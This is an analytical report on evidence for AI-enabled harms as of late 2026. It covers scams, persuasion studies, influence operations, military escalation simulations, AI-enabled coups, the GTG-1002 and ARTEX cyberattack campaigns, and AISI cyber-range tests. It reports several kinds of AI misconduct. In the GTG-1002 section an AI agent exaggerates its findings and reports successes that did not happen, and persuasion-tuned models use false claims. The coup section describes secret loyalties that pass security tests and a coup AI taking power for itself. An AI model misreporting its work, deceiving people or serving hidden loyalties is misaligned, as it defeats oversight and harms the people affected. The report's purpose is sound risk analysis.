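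The British figures are better evidence of a trend. According to Sims, reports mentioning AI rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 a year later, and losses from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Some of that increase probably reflects growing awareness of deepfakes. Tennant writes that criminals' use of AI drives much of the growth in UK fraud, but the article's totals do not separate AI's contribution. On the available evidence, AI is involved in a noticeable minority of scams, but nobody knows how many would have succeeded without it.

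### Persuasion experiments

Scammers and political campaigners both need to change people's minds, and researchers can test persuasion with volunteers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled persuaders who had strong reasons to try. The team, which includes researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford, released the preprint in June 2026 and later added a follow-up. The preprint covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

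In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a person arguing for the policy, and then rated it again. In the main experiment, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject. The next table shows how much more each group of persuaders shifted opinion than the control conversation did, and how much more persuasive AI was than people.

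| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

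All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the policies, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. AI was still more persuasive. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

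AI's lead over the coached debaters probably came from the amount of information it gave. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers restricted AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

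False claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as accurate ones, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The sums were also small, and people may be more careful with their own savings than with a bonus they have just received.

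Most of the effect on opinions did not last. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier AISI study published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues. This was the experiment with almost 77,000 participants that found a small gain from larger models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both methods had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual. A political group could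 therefore get much of this persuasive ability without a frontier model. But the methods also made models less accurate where they made them more persuasive.

### Influence operations and elections

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion, usually by people who hide who they are. Many now use AI, but the documented ones have had less impressive results than the experiments. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI described five campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and rated none above two on a six-point scale of impact. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its model Claude to run more than 100 false political personas and decide when they should comment on or share posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Before the 2024 presidential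 election, US intelligence agencies judged that AI was speeding up foreign influence campaigns but had not yet revolutionised them.

All these assessments predate the strongest models in the 2026 experiments, and they cover only detected operations. A company can see what happens on its own service, but not what a government does with an open-weight model on government computers. Even so, the assessments suggest that difficulty writing persuasive text was not what had limited these campaigns.

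Reaching voters is a more likely obstacle. Volunteers in a paid study spend 14 minutes with a political argument, but few voters will do that for a stranger. If a campaign got 2% of the electorate into such a conversation, with the same effect as in the experiments, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.26 points (0.02 × 12.9), and the shift would be about 0.04 points several months later. These points measure agreement with a policy, not votes, and many people who change their mind on one policy will still vote for the same party.

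Opponents can also use AI, which would cancel out some of the effects. Real campaigns have often struggled to persuade voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) analysed 49 field experiments in the US and found that the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was about zero.

The argument from reach is weaker for the companies that run popular chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already use these products every week, some of them to discuss politics, so the companies don't have to persuade them to start a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could influence political debates by choosing which positions its models will argue for. A slight bias across many conversations could have more effect than a covert campaign with a few thousand fake accounts, and outsiders would find it harder to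 detect.

### How researchers measure frequent harms

Crime reports are the most widely used evidence, but they miss most cases. Gallup found that only 13% of scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) or federal law enforcement. The share was 20% for losses of at least $2,000 and 3% for losses under $125. If AI led to a million extra scams of $100 each, victims would lose $100 million, but at these rates official losses would rise by only about $3 million. If it led to 10,000 extra scams of $10,000 each, victims would lose the same amount, but official losses would rise by about $20 million. Crime reports are therefore worst at showing a large increase in small frauds, which is the change one would most expect from cheap automation.

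Victim surveys include unreported cases, but their results depend on the question asked. An AP-NORC poll reported in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) found that about 30% of Americans had lost money or personal information to a scam. Gallup found that 24% had lost money. People may also hide a scam from their family, and surveys can't show AI's role when victims never knew it was involved.

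AI companies have a different kind of evidence, because they can see what people ask their models to do. Usage data can reveal a new type of fraud before any victim complains. However, it doesn't show how much victims lost, and a rise in the number of banned accounts may only mean that the company has become better at detecting misuse. Companies also choose what to publish, and reporting the operations they stopped is good for their reputation.

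Tests like AISI's, which measure how often a model agrees to help with criminal requests, are easy to repeat for every new model, but they don't measure how many criminals make such requests. AISI's tests can also make a model look safer than it is because they used single questions.

Randomised experiments are the best way to find out whether AI makes a difference. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Of those sent personalised emails written by AI, 54% clicked on a link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic emails. This is strong evidence that AI can match a skilled person at getting people to click. But the experiment does not show how many of them would have gone on to lose money, and researchers cannot ethically defraud people to find out. Volunteers may also be more trusting, or more attentive,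 than the public.

These biases do not all run in the same direction, so agreement between methods would be more convincing than a large number from any one of them. Little evidence links the experiments to actual losses. A bank could help by checking the messages and recordings from a random sample of confirmed frauds for signs of AI, although some of those checks would miss good fakes.

### Loss of trust

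Fraud and influence operations could contribute to an extreme outcome if they made people stop trusting institutions and one another. This is one route to the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes. There is some evidence for the early steps. A woman who lost money to a fake advertisement told Gallup that she was now afraid to buy jewellery from another website. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) found that politicians could regain some support after a scandal by falsely calling the story misinformation. This worked against written reports but not against video.

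The later steps are inference. Nobody has shown that AI-generated deception has left a government unable to manage a crisis, or how much deception that would take. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that the fears are overblown, because false stories were already plentiful before generative AI and most people see few of them, so a larger supply makes little difference. This is a good reply to worries about fake news articles, but it is less convincing for private conversations, because there were never enough patient, well-informed persuaders for every voter or victim to have one.

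### Military and nuclear decisions

AI could contribute to a catastrophe by making a bad decision about existing nuclear weapons more likely. Armed forces can use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets or interpret signals from warning satellites, and an error in any of these tasks could mislead a commander who has only minutes to respond.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are very rare. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, then an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. An officer who has learned to trust an accurate system may forget how rare real attacks are.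 Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, is well documented in other settings, but applying it to nuclear crises is an inference because there are very few cases to study.

The direct evidence on language models comes from simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of eight fictional countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and a model may act differently in a scenario it can identify as a game than when advising a real general. The study is a good reason not to hand such decisions to a language model, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a war is.

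Sceptics reply that governments have strong reasons to keep people in charge. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI might also reduce the danger if it identified false alarms more reliably or gave leaders more time to think. But the agreement does not settle how much AI may shape the information leaders see before they decide. Governments keep the details of their nuclear systems secret, so outsiders cannot easily check either side's claims.

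### A small group seizing power

*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025) starts with how people stage coups without AI. Coups usually need a lot of help, because soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running. Their refusal can stop a coup. The 1991 coup attempt in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. They identify three dangers:

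- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone in an AI company could secretly build a loyalty to themselves into AI systems, which would pass security tests and later act on that loyalty once an army was using them.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design, persuasion or hacking.

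Parts of this argument have some support. For example, researchers have given models simple hidden objectives in experiments, and a small number of companies control the most capable models. But the central claim is about AI that does not exist yet, since current systems cannot replace an army or a civil service. Extrapolating from today's models to ones that could is reasonable grounds for concern, but it gives no basis for estimating a probability.

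Slow adoption is one reason for doubt. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions take decades to reorganise around a new technology, a leader could not replace most soldiers with machines before parliaments, courts and rival officers noticed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely and could not easily use people to keep it under control, so the AI might take power for itself. The attempt would be no safer for everyone else if the plotters lost in this way.

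Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to the strongest ones with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Sharing access conflicts with a common response to cyber and biological risks, which is to limit the most capable models to a few trusted users. Such limits make it harder for criminals to get a model but also increase the advantage of those who have it. One compromise would be to give courts, legislators and outside auditors access to restricted models, or at least to records of how the government uses them, without releasing the models to the public.

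## Cyberattacks already carried out with AI

In the autumn of 2026, the European Commission, Canada and the UK each said that attackers had used AI against their computer systems, or probably had. There is good evidence that attackers used AI, but much less evidence that AI made the attacks possible or raised the total number of attacks.

### What AI adds to an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system. The attacker has to find a weakness, get in, obtain wider permissions and look for something worth taking. Programs have automated parts of this work for decades, but a person usually had to read the results of each stage and decide what to do next. AI agents can make many of those decisions, so an attack can move from one stage to the next without waiting for a person.

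Using AI makes intrusions faster. In an alert on 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's control of a system, in under three hours. According to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026), that figure described the fastest cases, not the average. Such speed is still a problem for organisations that expect to have days to notice an intruder.

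AI also lets a small group attack more targets. Suppose a group can examine 500 organisations a year by hand and gets into 2% of them, or ten. If AI agents let it examine 10,000 a year, it would get into 100 even if its success rate fell to 1% and it learned no new techniques.

AI makes it easier to search for vulnerabilities, which exposes systems that attackers used to ignore. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI found that ARTEX was particularly effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. A company may have spent heavily on protecting its main database and still be vulnerable through an application that a few suppliers use twice a year. The FBI also thinks such tools let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious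 traffic, which can set off alarms, but defenders may not have time to act on them.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) is the first detailed public account of an attack in which AI did most of the work. Anthropic said that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

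Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, which gave it evidence that outsiders lacked. But it did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account. It also had to correct its claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second. The attack made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could.

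The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. A simple program that tries 1,000 passwords does over 99% of the steps in a break-in, but it does not plan the attack. The difficulty of the AI's share of the work matters more, as does whether the group would have succeeded without AI. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details that did not work, so people had to check its results.

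The doubts about GTG-1002 were more about how much the AI had contributed than whether the attackers had used it. For a year, most of the evidence on the AI's contribution came from the company that made the model.

### The spread of ARTEX

ARTEX let many more organisations observe such attacks. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 as an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system with its owner's permission. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes how an operator gives the tool a target and an objective, and the tool divides the work among several AI agents. The agents use existing security tools and choose their next steps based on the results. ARTEX has no AI model of its own and connects to models from other companies.

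According to the FBI, attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse and said that it was meant only for authorised testing. As with an open-weight model, the withdrawal did not remove the copies other people already had. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) cites one security company's count of more than 130 variants in late November.

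CERT-EU, which handles computer security for the EU's institutions, warned in early November that it had seen AI-driven activity against the bodies it protects. It thought the activity highly likely involved the AI hacking tool ARTEX, and expected attackers to adopt ARTEX faster because it was publicly available. Microsoft later reported that several groups linked to China and North Korea were using the tool. The table shows the main campaigns collected in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

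| Campaign | Known targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through the software supplier ConnectWise | More than 2,250 customer organisations | At least 162 compromised |
| Espionage by a Chinese group, Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| Attack on South Korean banks | Three named banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| Attacks by a South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen; seven suspects arrested |

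In the ConnectWise case, the figure of 2,250 refers to attempts to sign in, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026), but Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the FBI alert gives it as the number of organisations the attackers gained access to. Confirmed compromises amount to about 7% of that figure. For Vapor Panda, the confirmed share is below 5%. Both shares could rise as investigators find more victims, but they suggest that most attempts failed or had no confirmed result.

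The FBI found that attackers most often connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially inexpensive ones from DeepSeek. Keeping a frontier model such as Mythos 5 from the public would not have stopped those attacks. Companies that sell access to their models can close attackers' accounts, but this is harder when attackers use someone else's account. Amazon's decoy systems recorded agents searching for login keys to commercial AI models, and attackers used stolen keys to pay for more searching.

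### Three attacks on governments

The European Commission, Canada's foreign ministry and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) all disclosed attacks within two weeks of each other. The table compares what officials said by the end of November.

| | European Commission | Canada's foreign ministry | UK Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | 22 October | 25 November | 26 November |
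| Publicly confirmed | 19 November | 30 November | 28 November |
| Role of AI | Attackers misused a publicly available AI tool | Officials believed attackers on government networks had used AI-enabled tools | The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack |
| Disruption | Several applications offline | Export-permit system offline until 28 November | Some online services offline; benefits and pensions still paid |
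| Still open | The tool, the attackers and whether the attack was over | The attackers, the tool and how much data they obtained | The attackers, the tool and whether they obtained any data |

The Commission was the most definite that the attackers had used AI. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the attack "an AI generated cyber campaign" (Help Net Security, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*). He did not say how investigators knew this. Politico reported that CERT-EU had identified ARTEX and that the attack had disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, but Regnier would not confirm those details.

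He also said there was no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which leaves open a breach affecting some of them. The Commission told Martin that it had notified affected individuals but did not explain how the attack had affected them (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

The office of Canada's chief information officer reported unauthorised activity on government networks over several weeks and attributed it to attackers who apparently used AI-powered tools. The foreign minister, Anita Anand, separately confirmed a breach of the export-permit system. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* quotes her as saying that officials found this breach after detecting the wider activity. The two are therefore probably connected, but she did not say in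 that statement what role AI played in the export-permit breach.

The British evidence is the weakest of the three. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) described "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" without mentioning AI. Two days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, and used the incident to support his argument for human control of AI. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK, 2026) rightly warns against treating his statement as a completed forensic finding. The urgent investigation Burnham had ordered had not yet reported.

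Help Net Security's article on Canada also mentions attacks on a US Treasury agency and on Czech government websites, but gives no evidence that either involved AI. Readers could easily assume they did because the article mentions them alongside attacks that did involve AI.

### Whether attackers used AI

The evidence for the ARTEX campaigns as a group is strong because several organisations obtained it in different ways. Check Point, a security company, gained access to the databases of ten badly configured copies of ARTEX. Amazon watched agents attack its decoys, although it had only moderate confidence that they came from ARTEX. South Korean police arrested people they suspected of using the tool. The evidence in the GTG-1002 case, by contrast, depended largely on one company's account.

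Nobody knows how common the attacks are. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel, of which 1,608 were still publicly accessible. Some may have belonged to legitimate testers. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* cites another company's finding that about 10% of around 1,500 such systems also ran a tool common in cyberattacks. Some of the other 90% may also have belonged to attackers, who can keep their other tools elsewhere. Scans also miss copies on private networks.

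AI's role in a single incident is harder to establish. ARTEX uses the same tools as human attackers, so the victim's records may look much the same either way. Great speed suggests automation, but programs without AI are fast too. The best evidence comes from the attackers' servers or their accounts with AI companies. None of the three governments had published such evidence, though their investigators may have had it.

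### Whether AI made the attacks possible

Showing that AI made an attack possible requires evidence that the same people could not have carried it out without AI. Most official technical assessments suggest that they could have. Canada's chief information officer's office said that "many of the underlying techniques and vulnerabilities are well known" and that AI helps attackers use them more quickly. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that recent attacks had exploited familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had, however, become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

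The US cybersecurity agency CISA reached a similar conclusion about misuse of ARTEX and comparable tools against American public bodies and infrastructure operators in November. It found that attackers had not fundamentally changed their methods, according to the Czech news report *Hackeři získali s AI nebezpečnou výhodu. Americké úřady vydaly varování* (Centrum.cz).

These findings are good evidence that AI had not invented a new kind of attack, but they do not show that every attacker could have managed without it. A well-known technique can still be too difficult for most people, and AI that could carry it out would help a beginner far more than an expert. How much difference AI made therefore depends on the attacker's skill.

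Some of the groups that Microsoft named were already highly capable. Salt Typhoon, for example, had broken into American telecommunications companies before ARTEX existed. For such a group, AI probably saves work. The South Korean gang is a more likely example of AI making attacks possible. If seven people with little training stole 8.2 million records, AI may have been essential. But the published accounts do not describe the suspects' skills or what they had managed before. The number of victims is not enough to show that AI was essential either, because more than 90 organisations is about 13 per suspect, and experienced criminals have attacked more than that with ordinary tools.

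The FBI's statement that ARTEX helps people with minimal expertise describes what the tool allows, without giving the number of beginners who have used it. Measuring how much the tool helps beginners would take a controlled experiment with inexperienced volunteers, and the incidents are no substitute for one.

Standard defences should still help when attackers exploit familiar weaknesses. The South Korean financial institutions, for instance, lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen defences. But ARTEX automates more of an attack than the older security tools they compare AI to. An organisation that takes a month to install a security update is in more danger when attackers can search continuously for the weakness it fixes.

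### Whether AI raised the number of attacks

On 27 October 2026, the head of Norway's National Security Authority, Arne Christian Haugstøyl, said that successful cyber operations against Norwegian organisations had tripled in the previous six months. The authority raised its national cyber risk level to high. *Норвегія заявила про високий рівень кіберризиків для національної безпеки* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet European Pravda, reports that the authority also said AI could be used in such operations, but that no such case had yet been recorded in Norway.

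AI may still have played a part, since victims often cannot tell whether attackers used it, but the authority's own evidence gives no reason to attribute the increase to AI. Political hostility could have contributed to the increase. In August, a pro-Russian group said it was attacking Norway because of its support for Ukraine, and claimed responsibility for an attack that disrupted government services. Better detection could also have contributed.

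The news reports do not give the number of incidents, which makes a great difference. If successful operations rose from three to nine, chance alone could explain it. Suppose the underlying rate had not changed, so that each of the 12 incidents was equally likely to fall in either half of the year. The chance that at least nine would fall in the second half is:

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 7%

The numerator is the number of ways in which 9, 10, 11 or 12 of the incidents could fall in that half. If the number had instead tripled from 30 to 90, the corresponding chance would be less than one in a million. Reports also differ on the period. UA.News' *Norway raises cyber risk level to high* says that the number tripled over the past year, whereas European Pravda quotes Haugstøyl as saying half a year.

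The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is more direct evidence about AI, but it does not show that the total number of attacks rose. If existing attackers adopted AI, for example, AI-assisted attacks could rise from five to 40 a month while the total stayed at 100. AI would raise the total only if it brought in new attackers or allowed existing ones to attack more often.

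Public records were not yet good enough to confirm such a rise, but the incentives give good reasons to expect one. People usually do more of something when it costs less, agents can keep working while their operators sleep, and one person can run several campaigns at once.

Serious incidents are often too few for their counts to show a moderate rise. CERT-EU says on its website (beside *Taking 'execute logging' a bit too literally*) that it responded to nine significant incidents in 2025. If nine were the true yearly average and incidents were independent, there would still be about a 4% chance of 15 or more in a year. A 50% increase would raise the average to only 13.5, which would be hard to distinguish from chance after one year. Minor attacks are more numerous, but organisations record them less consistently.

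### Gaps in the public record

The Commission disclosed the attack against it four weeks after detecting it, and only after Politico had published the story. Regnier said that defensive measures work better when they stay out of public view. This is a reasonable argument during an attack, but such delays mean that counts of public incidents are always incomplete for the most recent weeks. Counts can also overstate a rise in attacks. Once the FBI and CERT-EU had issued warnings about ARTEX, other organisations knew what to look for and journalists knew what to ask, so some of the announcements clustered in late November may reflect better detection and more publicity rather than more attacks.

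The attackers are also hard to identify. Microsoft linked the ConnectWise attack to a Chinese group, and Anthropic linked GTG-1002 to the Chinese state, but outsiders could not check all the evidence for either judgement. The Commission, Canada and the DWP did not name their attackers, so nobody can judge how much help those attackers needed from AI. Spies, criminals and legitimate testers can all run copies of ARTEX, so its use does not reveal who was running it.

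The organisations that supply the evidence also have an interest in what it shows. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and an AI company may want to show that it is vigilant. A breached department may find it less embarrassing to blame advanced AI than an old system it failed to update. These interests don't make the reports false, but they are a reason to give more weight to findings that several organisations reached independently.

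Even the attackers' records can overstate what an attack achieved. Amazon could not verify the results that agents reported on systems outside its monitoring, and Claude reported some successes in the GTG-1002 campaign that had not happened. An investigator who accepted such false reports from a captured server would overcount the victims.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Researchers cannot observe the same country in autumn 2026 both with and without AI, but they could compare attacks that AI tools help with a great deal to those they help with less. Suppose break-ins through neglected web services tripled after July, while thefts of laptops for their data rose by 20%. Better reporting or greater political tension might explain the 20% rise, but would be less likely to explain why the break-ins rose so much more.

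Decoy systems could provide another comparison, because their owner can keep their number and design constant and record every attempt. Amazon's published observations of ARTEX ran only from 3 October to 5 November, so they don't cover the period before its release. Several years of records from the same decoys would help distinguish a real rise in attacks from a rise in reporting, although they would miss attackers who target particular victims and never touch a decoy.

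## Whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack

The attacks of autumn 2026 disrupted individual organisations, mostly through familiar weaknesses. To cause tens of billions of dollars in damage, attackers would have to defeat much better defences, reach far more targets, or both. Nobody has yet done this with AI, so the evidence comes from simulated networks and from studies of what such an attack would require.

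### How a cyber range tests a model

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which researchers test attack or defence skills. To test a model, they give it a computer with some access to the network, a set of security tools and a goal, such as taking control of one part of the network. The model then works alone, choosing each step based on the last result, until it reaches the goal or its limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Because a model may act differently each time, researchers repeat the exercise, often ten times.

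AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had done so. The most reliable succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the second most reliable in six, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

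The Last Ones is an easy target because its designers built in a route to the goal, it has no defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Completing it shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access.

A model's score also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery. Each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same amount of extra progress, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails may only have needed more computing.

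### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the research part of the network in every completed run.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
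|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Defences | Weak | Separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software |
| Human defenders | None | None |
| First completion reported | April 2026 | December 2026 |

The next table takes its run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and its times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

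| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

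The models also worked in ways that AISI had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. According to AISI's technical report, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This matters because a model can find a planted route by recognising known weaknesses, whereas on Zero Energy the models had to work out a route that the designers had not intended.

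However, the test gave the models several advantages that a real attacker might not have:

- AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get them to do.
- Security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts or responded to the intrusion.
- A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. The test therefore says little about breaking in from outside.
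- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and used no cloud services, which AISI says is unusual today.
- The goal was narrow. Taking control of part of a network is not the same as stealing its data unnoticed or shutting down a business.

AISI plans a new version that corrects the mistake and tests models from both outside and inside the network. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

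The absence of human defenders is probably the most important of these limits. A 15-hour intrusion gives an alert security team time to respond, and the models may not be good at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but no better at evading detection (52% against 51%).

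Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against "fully hardened targets", while AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network. The two findings can both be true, because "hardened" has no standard meaning. (The same word appears in the definition of OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating, which both Astra models have received.)

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could improve them. This is a fair description of the models' ability on this network, but their success rate against real companies could be lower where there is a good security team. On the other hand, many companies have old systems and careless users, which Zero Energy lacked. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

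GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row on the Zero Energy network. If its true success rate there were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so it is very reliable on that network. But repeated runs on one network give almost no evidence about what share of other networks it could break into. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves, but says the test does not prove they can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

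### From one network to a national blackout

Losing control of a research network could ruin a company without causing a catastrophe. GovAI's 2026 study of the US power grid considers a much larger attack, with $100 billion in economic damage. It estimates that such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week.

A rough check supports the estimate. The estimate implies damage of $1,000 per person, or about $143 a day, while the US economy produces roughly $240 per person per day. A blackout would have to destroy the equivalent of about 60% of normal output. People can make up some lost work later, but food spoils and water pumps stop. In extreme cold or heat, the damage per person would be higher, so a smaller blackout might reach the same total.

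GovAI says this is four orders of magnitude, or about 10,000 times, more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. The best-known attack, in Ukraine in December 2015, cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. That is at most 56,000 customer-days without power. A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days, over 12,000 times as much. (The comparison is crude, because one customer can be a whole household.)

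GovAI examined two ways of causing such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could start a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part of the grid overloads others, and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found that the limit in both cases is the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than a single narrow technical bottleneck like the exploit that was the main obstacle in the worm model.

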